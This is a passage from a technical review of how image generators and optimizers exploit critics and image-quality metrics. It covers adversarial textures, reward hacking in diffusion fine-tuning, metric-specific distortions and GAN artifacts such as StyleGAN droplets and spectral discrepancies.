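Developers can also make the critic less sensitive to small perturbations. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. Randomized smoothing replaces the score f(x) with its average over noisy copies of the image, E[f(x + η)], where η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

Kaur and colleagues ran gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained one and a smoothed one. The ordinary classifier produced noise, while the other two produced images that resembled the target class, without any frequency penalty or change of coordinates. More smoothing tended to produce a single coherent object instead of scattered parts. Some repetition remained, such as several overlapping dishes in an image of a solar dish. Smoothing may not be the only cause of the improvement,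 since the underlying network had also been trained on noisy images.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. They assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. At any image, the gradient g splits into a part along the surface and a part g_off that points away from it. Small random noise with variance σ² per pixel produces a mean squared change in the score of σ²|g|², and the noise pointing away from the surface contributes σ²|g_off|². The off-surface share of the critic's sensitivity to noise is therefore |g_off|²/|g|².

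A critic that is insensitive to unnatural changes must have a gradient that points mostly toward natural ones. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradient will look meaningful if it also concentrates on the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. They found that robust training methods do make networks less sensitive to unnatural changes than to natural ones, and that this difference correlates well with how closely a critic's gradients match those of a generative model. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that they became more robust.

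Object-like gradients do not prove that a critic is safe to optimize against. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful will also be robust, and built a classifier to support the idea. It receives several noisy, reduced copies of each image and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. Gradient ascent on the classifier, starting from a plain grey image, produced recognizable apples and girls.

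In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained this classifier from the published code and attacked it with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. A standard suite of attacks left 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Stronger attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The classifier's randomness and its rule for combining predictions had made its gradients misleading. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that averaged the predictions instead. They also averaged gradients over many random draws and took more attack steps.

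Only some of the resulting perturbations looked meaningful. Object-like gradients therefore show what simple ascent is likely to find, but a more thorough optimizer may still find a texture that exploits the critic.

Similar ideas are now used to train image generators. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) flattens the reward model without retraining it, so that its score changes less abruptly, and takes gradients from the flattened version. Flattening with respect to both the image and the model's weights reduced reward hacking most.

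### How a pretrained generator delays fine textures

A pretrained generator restricts the search much more than a change of coordinates does. Direct noise optimization, like DOODL, keeps the generator's weights fixed and runs gradient ascent on the starting noise. Every result is therefore something the generator can produce, but it may be something it would almost never produce from ordinary random noise. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) calls reward hacking with such unusual outputs a critical issue and adds a penalty to keep the starting noise statistically plausible.

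Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, report that the penalty is not enough. They used direct noise optimization to raise PickScore, a preference model's score, for images from the generator SDXL. In four examples, the score rose by 3.0 to 3.8 points over 30 steps. With more steps, unnatural noise appeared in finely textured areas and the images deteriorated severely. The evidence is a few pictures, with no measurement of their spectra, and it comes from the developers of a competing method. Optimization can also cause failures unrelated to texture. In an example from *MIRA* (2025), optimizing the starting noise for aesthetic quality gave a high-scoring image that no longer followed the prompt, which asked for a fly.

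The generator's response to different frequencies may explain why the textures take time to appear. Ye and colleagues added equally strong perturbations in eight frequency bands to SDXL's starting noise and averaged the effects over 100 prompts. The higher the frequency, the less the perturbation changed the result.

Their theory explains this by when the generator can recover each frequency. During generation, the partly denoised image is x_t = α(t)x_1 + σ(t)x_0, where x_1 is the final image and x_0 is the starting noise. As generation proceeds, α grows and σ shrinks. The generator can recover a frequency ω only once the image has more power than the noise at that frequency. Before that time, t_ω, a perturbation shrinks in proportion to σ, and afterwards it grows in proportion to α. The total gain G(ω) is therefore proportional to σ(t_ω)/α(t_ω), which equals the square root of the image's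 power at ω. If that power falls as ω^−β, the gain falls as ω^(−β/2). Ye and colleagues measured β at about 1.29 for the compressed images on which SDXL operates.

The generator thus acts much like the change of coordinates in feature visualization. Backpropagation multiplies the critic's gradient by G to get the change in the starting noise, and the generator multiplies that change by G again to produce the change in the image. The image therefore changes in proportion to G², or ω^−1.29, so a component at eight times the frequency moves about 15 times less for the same gradient. Early steps should mostly alter layout and shading, and fine textures should build up once those changes no longer improve the critic's score much.

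This matches the drift in the examples, but it is an inference. Ye and colleagues measured the damping but did not measure the order in which coarse and fine changes appear. Their theory also treats frequencies as independent, and it describes the compressed image but omits the decoder that produces the final pixels.

Spectral Evolution Search keeps the high-frequency part of the starting noise fixed and searches only the low-frequency part. It samples candidates, keeps the best ones and draws new candidates around them, without using a gradient. After 200 candidates, it reached an aesthetic score of 6.49, compared with 5.96 when the same search covered all frequencies and 5.84 when it covered only the high ones. Scores from critics not used in the search generally rose too. But the method differs from direct noise optimization in both restricting the frequencies and not using a gradient,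 so we can't tell from comparing them which difference prevents the textures.

Changing the generator's weights can remove the protection, because training can alter how the generator treats fine detail. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes drastic artifacts when SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator, is fine-tuned directly on differentiable rewards, and attributes much of the gain in reward to them. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, fine-tuning lowered the score with four generation steps from 0.73 to 0.62. A separate network that adjusts the starting noise raised the score to 0.77, but required one extra network evaluation per image.

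### Are gradient-based methods more prone to textures?

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL, which backpropagates a preference model's score into the generator, quickly raised the score but made the model produce "over-detailed images with high-frequency noise". According to Hong and colleagues, the same paper hypothesizes that such methods are more susceptible to reward hacking because they have direct access to the critic's gradient. It proposes policy-gradient learning as a more robust alternative.

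There are good theoretical reasons to expect a difference. Suppose a policy-gradient method explores by adding normally distributed noise η, with standard deviation σ, directly to an image. Its update then estimates

E[R(x + η)η]/σ² = ∇E[R(x + η)],

where R is the critic's score. The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed critic, the same average that Kaur and colleagues used. A texture that works only in exact alignment with the critic gains little from it.

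The estimate is also very noisy. For a linear critic with n input dimensions and N samples, its typical cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(N/(N + n)). With 1,000 samples and a 512 by 512 colour image, this is about 0.036, so a step raises the score only about 1/28 as much as a step of the same length along the exact gradient. The gap is smaller for real diffusion models, because they explore during denoising and update weights that all images share. A pattern that raises the score in every image can accumulate over many batches. Policy-gradient learning should therefore be slow to find a texture tailored to one image, but it can still learn a pattern that works in most images.

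The experiments partly support this. Hong and colleagues tuned the image model Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning and found oversaturated colours and distorted or duplicated objects, much coarser flaws than the noise from ReFL. But the two experiments used different generators, critics and training lengths. *GARDO* (2025) describes both extreme saturation and visual noise as ways generators exploit reward models.

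Tighkhorshid and colleagues made the closest direct comparison. Policy-gradient learning beat backpropagation by 2.9 points of FID with CLIP as the critic, but by only 1.2 when they replaced CLIP with the average of four critics. This is consistent with backpropagation exploiting weaknesses specific to CLIP, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure, and FID doesn't measure fine texture specifically. When they ran policy-gradient learning for too long, artifacts appeared earlier at larger scales and resolutions. The linear argument predicts greater vulnerability at higher resolution, although Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the effect to faster convergence.

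The evidence so far suggests that access to the critic's gradient makes fine noise more likely, but not that policy-gradient learning leads to less reward hacking overall. Policy-gradient outputs may look cleaner only because the method has raised the score less. Backpropagation can learn far faster, so the two methods can differ greatly in how much they have optimized after the same number of steps.

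*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with another safeguard, a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards. A fair test of gradient access would likewise stop both methods at the same proxy score, using the same generator and critic, and then compare high-frequency power and human ratings.

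## Distortions that image quality metrics fail to penalize

Many full-reference image metrics can give an excellent score to an output that looks much worse than the original. This is the opposite of the weakness behind adversarial textures. The distortions that optimization leaves depend on what the metric ignores, so signatures tend to differ between metrics.

### Metrics that merge different images

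Most metrics convert the original and the output into another representation, such as a map of edge strengths or the features of a neural network, and then compare the results. The conversion is injective if different images always have different representations. If some different images have the same representation, no later step can distinguish them. Image-quality researchers call a non-injective conversion surjective, although in mathematics that word only means that every possible representation belongs to at least one image.

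Suppose an original image has two pixels with brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and a metric depends only on their sum:

D = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)².

The original gets a perfect score of zero, but so do (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and every other split of the same total. Both pixels have the gradient 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so gradient descent changes them equally and preserves the difference between them. The result therefore depends on the starting image. Starting from (0.9, 0.5), gradient descent stops at (0.7, 0.3), with the brighter pixel on the wrong side. A network that generates the pixels doesn't have to preserve their difference, so its output can drift to any split of the total without penalty.

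Adding a weak second term makes the metric injective:

D = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + 0.0001(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)².

Now only the original scores zero. But the badly wrong image (1, 0) scores 0.000144, the same as a copy of the original with each pixel 0.006 too bright. Injectivity ensures that only the original gets a perfect score, but it doesn't ensure that the metric ranks the other images sensibly.

*Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces DISTS, a metric that compares images using features from VGG. Because VGG discards information at each stage, DISTS includes the original pixels as an extra set of features. It also replaces VGG's max pooling with a smoother operation, because max pooling can introduce visible artifacts.

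For each feature map, DISTS compares overall averages and detailed structure:

- l = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)/(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)
- s = (2σ_xy + c₂)/(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)

Here μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_xy the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The denominator of s exceeds its numerator by the variance of x − y, so s equals 1 only if the two maps differ by a constant. The term l equals 1 only if their means are equal, so when both terms are applied to the pixels themselves, only the original image gets a perfect score.

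### Recovering a known image

A simple way to test the extent to which a metric treats different images as equivalent is to start from a damaged image, adjust its pixels to optimize the metric, and see whether the original comes back. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) ran this test on 17 metrics, 12 of them hand-designed formulas and five using neural networks. They started once from random noise and once from a JPEG-compressed copy. The test used no generator, so a generator's architecture could not have caused the artifacts.

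Optimizing each metric produced an image that scored much better than the starting image. Optimizing any of three hand-designed metrics (MS-SSIM, PAMSE and NLPD) or the learned metric DISTS recovered the original. Optimizing many of the others didn't, and with some it made the picture worse. With the learned metrics DeepIQA and PieAPP, it turned the JPEG into an image of visibly lower quality.

GTI-CNN and GMSD both failed badly when optimization started from noise, because each ignores some of the information in an image. GTI-CNN, a learned metric, was designed to ignore small geometric changes and discards a great deal of structure as a result. GMSD, a formula, compares only brightness gradients, not brightness itself. LPIPS, which uses VGG features, recovered most details but left some visible artifacts.

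With metrics that merge images, optimization generally recovered more structure when it started from the JPEG than when it started from noise. The two-pixel example predicts this, because the JPEG already has roughly the right brightness in each area and the optimization doesn't need to change it.

### Training 44 networks on 11 metrics

For the main experiment, Ding and colleagues removed metrics that performed poorly in the recovery test or resembled others, and added the mean absolute error between pixels (MAE). Of the resulting 11 metrics, LPIPS and DISTS are learned and the other nine are hand-designed. They used each metric to train a network for each of four tasks:

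- removing noise
- removing blur
- enlarging an image fourfold (super-resolution)
- compressing an image to at most 0.25 bits per pixel

For each task, all 11 networks had the same architecture, training images and initial training on MAE, so differences between their outputs should come from the metrics. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored best on that metric. Bad pictures were therefore usually due to a bad metric rather than failed training.

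Twenty-five people then compared pairs of outputs, with the original shown between the two, and had to choose the better one. The 4,400 pairs covered 20 test images, and at least five people judged each pair. Ding and colleagues converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

DISTS and LPIPS came first and second in every task except noise removal. In deblurring they scored 3.23 and 3.10, while MAD, a formula, came third with 0.48. The gap between LPIPS and MAD corresponds to viewers choosing the LPIPS result about 93% of the time. In noise removal, MS-SSIM (0.70) and MAE (0.65) led, but five other metrics were close behind. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that noise removal requires a network to separate an existing signal from noise, while the other three tasks require it to restore information missing from the input. MS-SSIM was not significantly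 better than MAE in any task.

They also compared each metric's ranking of the 11 networks with the viewers' ranking. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Metric | Type | Noise removal | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | formula | 0.527 | 0.164 | 0.309 | 0.455 |
| MS-SSIM | formula | 0.564 | 0.127 | 0.455 | 0.346 |
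| VIF | formula | 0.273 | 0.600 | 0.418 | 0.018 |
| CW-SSIM | formula | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| MAD | formula | 0.418 | 0.455 | 0.346 | 0.382 |
| FSIM | formula | 0.236 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.127 |
| GMSD | formula | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| VSI | formula | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| NLPD | formula | 0.491 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.309 |
| LPIPS | learned | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
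| DISTS | learned | 0.346 | 0.891 | 0.782 | 0.855 |

With only 11 networks to rank, a correlation must exceed about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. LPIPS exceeds this threshold in all four tasks and DISTS in three, but no formula-based metric does in any.

Optimization directly causes part of this. Suppose a metric ranks ten networks exactly as viewers do, but ranks an eleventh, which was trained on that metric, first where viewers rank it last. That one error reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5. In noise removal and deblurring, viewers did rank the network trained on GMSD last. But GMSD's correlations on those tasks were below 0.1, so it must also have misranked networks trained on other metrics.

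Standard benchmarks did little to reveal that image quality metrics miss some distortions. On LIVE, a collection of distorted photographs with human ratings, the published correlations with those ratings were 0.960 for GMSD and 0.932 for LPIPS. Such collections mostly contain common distortions like blur, added noise and JPEG compression, but optimization can produce distortions they don't include.

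### The signature of each metric

**Blur** came mainly from MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD, even though the last two had recovered the original in the first test. A damaged image rarely contains enough information to determine the original, so the network has to guess. If the pixels in a patch of grass have variance v, a flat patch of the average colour has an expected squared error of v. An equally realistic patch with its blades in different places has an expected squared error of 2v, because the variances of the two patches add, so the blurred patch scores better. Minimizing MAE gives the median instead of the average. If dark blades cover 30% of the pixels in unknown positions, the best guess under MAE is the light background everywhere.

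**Ringing**, in which ripples run alongside edges, appeared in images optimized for FSIM, VSI and GMSD. All three metrics rely heavily on the magnitude of brightness gradients and give too little weight to other features, such as brightness itself. In one dimension, the values 0, 1, 2 and the values 0, 1, 0 both change by a magnitude of 1 at each step, so a metric that compares only these magnitudes can't distinguish a steady slope from a ripple. It also can't detect a constant added to every pixel, which probably explains why optimizing for GMSD produced rather dark images. GMSD also gives a perfect score of zero when the damage is equally severe everywhere, because its score is the standard deviation of gradient similarity across the image.

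**White dots** were typical of images optimized with MAD. For strong distortions, MAD compares simple statistics of the responses of filters tuned to stripes of different widths and orientations. Many unnatural images can share these statistics with a natural one, and Ding and colleagues conclude that MAD cannot detect the differences.

**Exaggerated contrast** appeared in images optimized for VIF, which estimates how much of the original's information survives in the output. The suspected cause is that VIF normalizes its score using statistics of the original alone. To simplify, suppose the output is y = ax, where a is its contrast relative to the original x. The ratio σ_xy/σ_x² then equals a, so it keeps rising as contrast increases. If the normalization also includes the output's variance, the score becomes 2σ_xy/(σ_x² + σ_y²) = 2a/(1 + a²), which is highest at a = 1, when the output's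 contrast matches the original's.

The video metric VMAF has a similar weakness. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) reports that sharpening and contrast adjustment raised VMAF scores with almost no effect on SSIM, the single-scale version of MS-SSIM. Developers later released VMAF NEG, which was meant to resist such manipulation. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) reports that sharpening and a change in the brightness curve still raised VMAF NEG scores by up to 23.6%.

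**Colour and brightness errors** occurred with many metrics. MS-SSIM and NLPD were designed for greyscale images, and applying them separately to red, green and blue ignores how the channels combine into a hue. In one compressed picture, optimizing for NLPD produced a red tint, and optimizing for VIF washed out the colours. Optimizing for CW-SSIM, which was designed to tolerate small shifts and rotations, added periodic patterns to compressed images. CW-SSIM received the lowest score in the study, −4.26.

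Images optimized for LPIPS or DISTS have a less obvious signature, which is invented detail. In super-resolution, optimizing for DISTS can produce plausible texture that differs from the original. In noise removal, optimizing for either metric sometimes left noise in smooth areas, apparently because the noise resembles natural texture in the metric's features. DISTS tolerates invented texture by design, since its developers trained it to give small distances between different patches of the same texture.

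These signatures can narrow down which metric a developer used, but Ding and colleagues caution that specific distortions also depend on the starting point, the network's architecture and the optimization method. Ringing, for instance, points to a group of gradient-based formulas rather than a single one.

### Raising the score of an injective metric

DISTS recovered the original from every starting point, but altering a picture can still raise its DISTS score without improving it. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained one small network for each of four metrics. Each network altered photographs before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher against the unaltered original. They then asked 531 people to choose between images compressed with and without the alteration.

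VIF scored the altered version higher in 76.3% of cases, but people chose it in only 1.3%. For LPIPS, the figures were 90.0% and 32.2%, and for DISTS, 73.8% and 22.4%. DISTS's injective representation didn't prevent exploitation, because compression had already ruled out a perfect copy and the result depended on how DISTS ranked imperfect ones.

Other metrics often detected the alteration. SSIM and PSNR (squared error on a logarithmic scale) detected it best, even though both predict human ratings poorly. DISTS did not detect the alterations that raised LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. This suggests choosing a held-out critic for how much it differs from the training critic as well as for its accuracy.

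### Good judges and good training targets

Choosing a critic by its agreement with human ratings may be a mistake if accurate metrics can be poor training targets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, tested this with six metrics built like DISTS but on different networks. Five used networks pretrained on images, and the sixth used VGG-16 with random weights throughout, including those that combine its features into a score.

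Researchers measured the accuracy of six image quality metrics on four collections of human-rated images and used each metric to train the same super-resolution network, SwinIR. The metric based on a random network was the least accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.638 compared with 0.853 for trained VGG-16, but it was the second best when used as the only training target. The outputs of SwinIR trained this way scored 57.99 on a scale from 1 to 100, behind trained VGG-16 at 59.37 but ahead of Swin Transformer (57.85), ConvNeXt (56.53), ResNet-50 (54.37) and CLIP's image encoder (42.04). Training on pixel error alone gave 51.98.

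One possible explanation is that random filters keep most of the information in an image. A network trained to recognize objects learns to ignore differences that don't affect an object's identity, some of which may matter for picture quality. An earlier comparison, *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023), likewise found no strong correlation between a network's accuracy at recognizing objects and its usefulness as a perceptual loss.

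The VGG-based loss produced checkerboards. Adding pixel error barely reduced them, but adding an adversarial loss reduced them substantially. Results from different metrics also became much more alike. The standard deviation of the six average scores fell from 5.86 with the perceptual loss alone to 1.56 with perceptual, pixel and adversarial losses together. A signature that identifies a metric when the metric is used alone may therefore be hard to find in a model trained with a discriminator.

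With perceptual and adversarial losses, the random network lost its advantage, scoring 55.71 while the five trained networks all scored between 61.6 and 62.2.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the link between how accurately a metric assesses images and how well it works as a training target is especially weak when an adversarial loss is involved. Their averages support this only in part. The rank correlation between the two is 0.20 for the perceptual loss alone, 0.43 with pixel error added, 0.31 with an adversarial loss added instead, and 0.89 with all three losses. Six metrics are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the networks trained with all three losses differ little. The results show that a metric can assess images poorly and still work well as a training target, but they do not show that accuracy is irrelevant.

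A more serious limitation is that no people rated the super-resolution outputs. Four learned models (MANIQA, LIQE, DeQA-Score and VisualQuality-R1) scored them without using the originals. Zhang and colleagues were reasonably concerned that full-reference metrics would favour networks trained on similar metrics, but the models they used instead also have weaknesses.

The four models' scores sometimes differed sharply. Of the six networks, the one trained with a loss from CLIP's encoder and pixel error scored highest on LIQE and lowest on MANIQA. With all three losses, the outputs of three networks also scored slightly higher on LIQE than the original photographs. LIQE probably overrates some features of these outputs, though they could conceivably look better than the originals.

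Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *FinPercep-RM* that MANIQA and a similar model, CLIP-IQA, gave a subtly distorted image almost the same score as its original, while people rated it much lower. When they used either model as a reward for super-resolution, the outputs developed local artifacts and an unrealistic, painterly look. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *OARS*, where reinforcement learning raised perceptual scores while the outputs lost the content and structure of the input. Such models can therefore give high scores to images with the flaws that a perceptual loss might introduce.

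### What viewers saw in compressed images

Two viewing tests of image compression provide evidence on some of these points. In *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance*, Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023) trained one compression model on each of nine metrics and recruited 120 people online to compare the results. They included file size in the training loss and criticize the compression experiment by Ding and colleagues for leaving it out.

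The two studies share many findings. In both, DISTS was among the best metrics, squared error produced blur, and NLPD and GMSD caused colour shifts and low contrast. Mohammadi and Ascenso excluded VIF and CW-SSIM after early trials because some metrics of this kind performed poorly or made training unstable.

The findings conflict mainly on MS-SSIM. It matched DISTS overall and gave the best results for five of six images at the medium file size, but Ding and colleagues had ranked it well below both learned metrics. The difference may come from including file size in the loss, from the small number of images, or from not showing the online participants the original. Without the original for comparison, people may overlook a colour shift unless the colour is obviously wrong. In a portrait compressed to a small file, the MS-SSIM version had an unnatural skin colour and received only 8% of the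 preferences.

In another heavily compressed image, optimizing for DISTS and LPIPS produced ringing, while optimizing for MS-SSIM gave a sharper result. Ringing is therefore not reliable evidence that a developer used a gradient-based formula.

Mohammadi, Wu and Ascenso (2024), in *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression*, took a model trained on squared error and MS-SSIM and fine-tuned a second version with a perceptual loss (LPIPS) and an adversarial loss added. Twenty people then saw the original image displayed between the two models' outputs and chose the closer match, or stated no preference.

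At the two smallest file sizes, 0.06 and 0.12 bits per pixel, the fine-tuned version received more than half the votes. At 0.5 and 0.75 bits per pixel, 58% and 75% of responses showed no preference. The results were probably even more similar than those percentages suggest, because the researchers had removed the most similar pairs to shorten the test. A larger file determines more of the picture, so the training loss has less effect on it.

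## What remains when the critic keeps learning

A GAN's discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, unlike a fixed image quality metric. In principle, this should erase artifact signatures, because any flaw the discriminator can detect soon lowers the score it gives.

### A visible flaw, round by round

Suppose a generator leaves a bright dot in the corner of every image, and no real image has one. Let s be the dot's brightness relative to its surroundings, starting at 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the discriminator's output depends only on the dot. It gives each image a probability of being real of D = 1/(1 + e^(ws)), where the weight w starts at 0, so at first every image gets 0.5. One round of training has two steps:

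1. The discriminator's update lowers −log(1 − D) on generated images and −log D on real ones. With a step size of 1, w rises from 0 to 0.5. An image with the dot now gets 0.38, while a real image still gets 0.5.
2. The generator's update lowers −log D on its own images. The slope of this loss with respect to s is w/(1 + e^(−ws)), or 0.31, so the dot's brightness falls from 1 to 0.69.

The next round reduces the brightness to 0.19, and the third overshoots to −0.28, which makes the dot slightly dark. Dark dots now score above 0.5, so w begins to fall. Developers often penalize the size of the discriminator's gradient because the brightness would otherwise keep swinging between light and dark. With a critic frozen at w = −0.5, the dot would instead keep getting brighter for the whole run.

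More generally, suppose a flaw appears in a share p of real images and q of generated ones. The best discriminator that looks only at this flaw gives a flawed image a probability p/(p + q) of being real. If p is 1% and q is 50%, that probability is 0.02, and once q has fallen to 1%, it is 0.5. Training therefore reduces the flaw only until it is as common in generated images as in real ones. If JPEG blocks are common in the training photographs, the generator should learn to reproduce them.

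A discriminator learns features specific to the generator it trains against. Zhang and colleagues found that discriminators suppressed artifacts well in super-resolution, but that the discriminators' features were of little use as a starting point for image quality metrics.

A flaw can survive this process if the discriminator cannot detect it, or if the generator cannot avoid it without a larger loss elsewhere.

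### Droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, Nvidia's GAN for high-resolution images, left a blob like a water droplet in most of its pictures. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blob in all the generator's internal feature maps from 64 by 64 resolution upward, even when it was hard to see in the final image. This puzzled them, because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent artifact.

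They traced it to a normalization layer that rescales each feature map to a set mean and variance, which can erase information about the maps' relative strengths. They hypothesize that the generator gets around this by creating a small, very strong spike. For example, adding 48 to a patch of 16 values in a 64-by-64 map with a variance of 1 raises the variance by about 16 × 48²/4,096 = 9. The layer then divides the whole map by about √10, which reduces everything outside the patch to about a third of its former strength. The height of the spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map.

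Removing the normalization eliminated the droplets. The roughly 0.1% of StyleGAN images without a droplet were severely corrupted, which suggests that the later layers depended on the droplet.

The redesigned network, StyleGAN2, normalizes the convolution weights instead. It divides each weight by the square root of the sum of squares of all the weights that feed the same output map. This divisor doesn't depend on the values in the map, so a spike can't change it. The droplets disappeared without any change to the discriminator. FID on faces fell only from 4.40 to 4.39, although the new normalization had removed a flaw from most of the images.

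*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports droplets in a different network that uses the same kind of layer, which supports the diagnosis. It proposes keeping the normalization but limiting the scale and offset applied afterwards to between 0 and 1.

The generator seems to have depended on the droplet, even though it was a flaw. But Karras and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the discriminator penalized it, so a weak penalty may also have helped it persist.

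### Texture that sticks to the screen

Another flaw in StyleGAN2 is obvious only in motion. If the generator's input changes gradually so that a head turns, hair and fur tend to stay at the same pixel coordinates instead of moving with the head. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by averaging images of an animal made from slightly different inputs. Much of the fur stayed sharp in the average, whereas it would have blurred evenly if it had moved with the animal.

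The discriminator scores still images one at a time, and each frame can look realistic by itself. It can therefore do little to penalize texture that fails to move.

To fix a texture to the screen, the generator needs information about each pixel's position. Image borders and per-pixel noise inputs provide some of it. So does aliasing, in which frequencies too high for a grid of pixels turn into false patterns at lower frequencies. For example, enlarging a 4-by-4 grid to 8 by 8 by copying values leaves traces that distinguish even columns from odd ones. Each further enlargement does the same at a finer scale, in effect adding another binary digit to the position. The nonlinear functions between layers also cause aliasing, because they create frequencies that the grid can't represent.

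StyleGAN3 redesigned the generator and left the discriminator unchanged. The new generator has no noise inputs, extends the image beyond its borders during processing, and uses much stronger filters against aliasing. It temporarily doubles the resolution to apply each nonlinear function, then filters out the excess frequencies.

"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" measured sticking by comparing two images, one made by shifting the generator's input and the other by shifting its finished output. The match improved from 16.2 decibels in a version of StyleGAN2 to 63.0 in StyleGAN3. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the typical error fell from about 0.31 to 0.0014. FID improved only from 4.79 to 4.62. Partway through the redesign, it had worsened to 6.35 while the match had improved to 30.6 decibels. FID compares collections of still images, so it is as poorly suited to detecting sticking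 as the discriminator is.

The teeth in StyleGAN3's faces still stick, failing to move correctly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator accidentally favours front teeth at certain pixel positions. This is plausible because the training photographs are aligned, which puts most people's teeth in nearly the same place. But the original StyleGAN had a similar flaw, which the 2019 paper attributed to a training schedule that added higher resolutions in stages. Nobody has yet tested the newer explanation by changing the discriminator.

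### The dispute over high frequencies

GAN images can also contain the wrong amount of fine detail without any visible pattern. To measure this, researchers average an image's Fourier spectrum around circles of equal frequency, which gives a curve of power against frequency. In photographs, the curve falls all the way to the highest frequencies. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reports that the curve levels off in images from several generators, including StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

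Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, blamed the layers that enlarge the image. Transposed convolution with a stride of 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after every value and then applying an ordinary convolution. For a row of N values a_j, the spectrum after inserting the zeros is

Σ_j a_j e^(−2πi·2jk/(2N)) = Σ_j a_j e^(−2πi·jk/N), for k = 0, …, 2N − 1.

The right-hand side repeats after N steps, so the enlarged row contains a second, full-strength copy of the original spectrum at frequencies that should be nearly empty. The convolution has to filter this copy out. Interpolation suppresses the copy by averaging neighbouring values, but this leaves too little power at high frequencies.

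Durall and colleagues confirmed both effects in a small autoencoder trained only on squared error, without a discriminator. Adding a loss on the spectrum didn't correct the spectral error when a single 3-by-3 convolution followed the enlargement, but it greatly reduced the error with three 5-by-5 convolutions. Simple classifiers that used the spectral curve detected generated faces with up to 100% accuracy. They concluded that the problem affects common generators regardless of architecture.

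Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung disputed this in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021). They reasoned that only the last enlarging step could directly produce the highest frequencies, since earlier layers work at lower resolutions. They changed that step in three GANs and kept the rest of the generator, the discriminator and the training method the same. The 13 versions of the step inserted zeros, copied the nearest value or interpolated linearly, with convolutions that varied in size and number.

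All 15 runs with inserted zeros had the wrong spectrum, while 22 of the 24 runs with copying or linear interpolation matched real faces reasonably well. The researchers judged the match by eye, but a detector trained on images from the original GANs gave similar results. It caught 68% to nearly 100% of images from the modified versions with inserted zeros, and at most 0.5% of those from the other modified versions. The pattern was less reliable in StarGAN, an image-translation model, where linear interpolation avoided the discrepancy but copying did not.

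Their FID scores also show that a wrong spectrum can have little effect on a standard metric. In two of the three GANs, every modified version with inserted zeros had a better FID than every version with copying or interpolation.

The last layer can therefore determine whether the spectrum is wrong, but this doesn't explain why the discriminator fails to correct it. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested the generator and discriminator separately to find out why. They used photographs of faces and artificial images with two equally strong spectral peaks, at about 10% and 80% of the highest frequency.

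In the generator test, squared error between pixels replaced the discriminator. Generators that upsample by inserting zeros learned both peaks equally fast but added excess power at the highest frequency. Adding a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum removed the excess, so the generator can avoid it if the training signal penalizes it enough.

The discriminator test left out the generator and used the discriminator's gradient to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. Both peaks again appeared at about the same pace, but the weak frequencies between them remained wrong. So the discriminator can detect high frequencies but has trouble with weak ones. In natural images, the high frequencies are also the weak ones, because power falls steeply as frequency rises.

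StyleGAN3 provides further evidence that discriminators can detect high frequencies. In one version, the generator sometimes learned to produce high frequencies slightly late, which made fakes so easy to identify that training collapsed. Karras and colleagues prevented this by blurring every image the discriminator received early in training.

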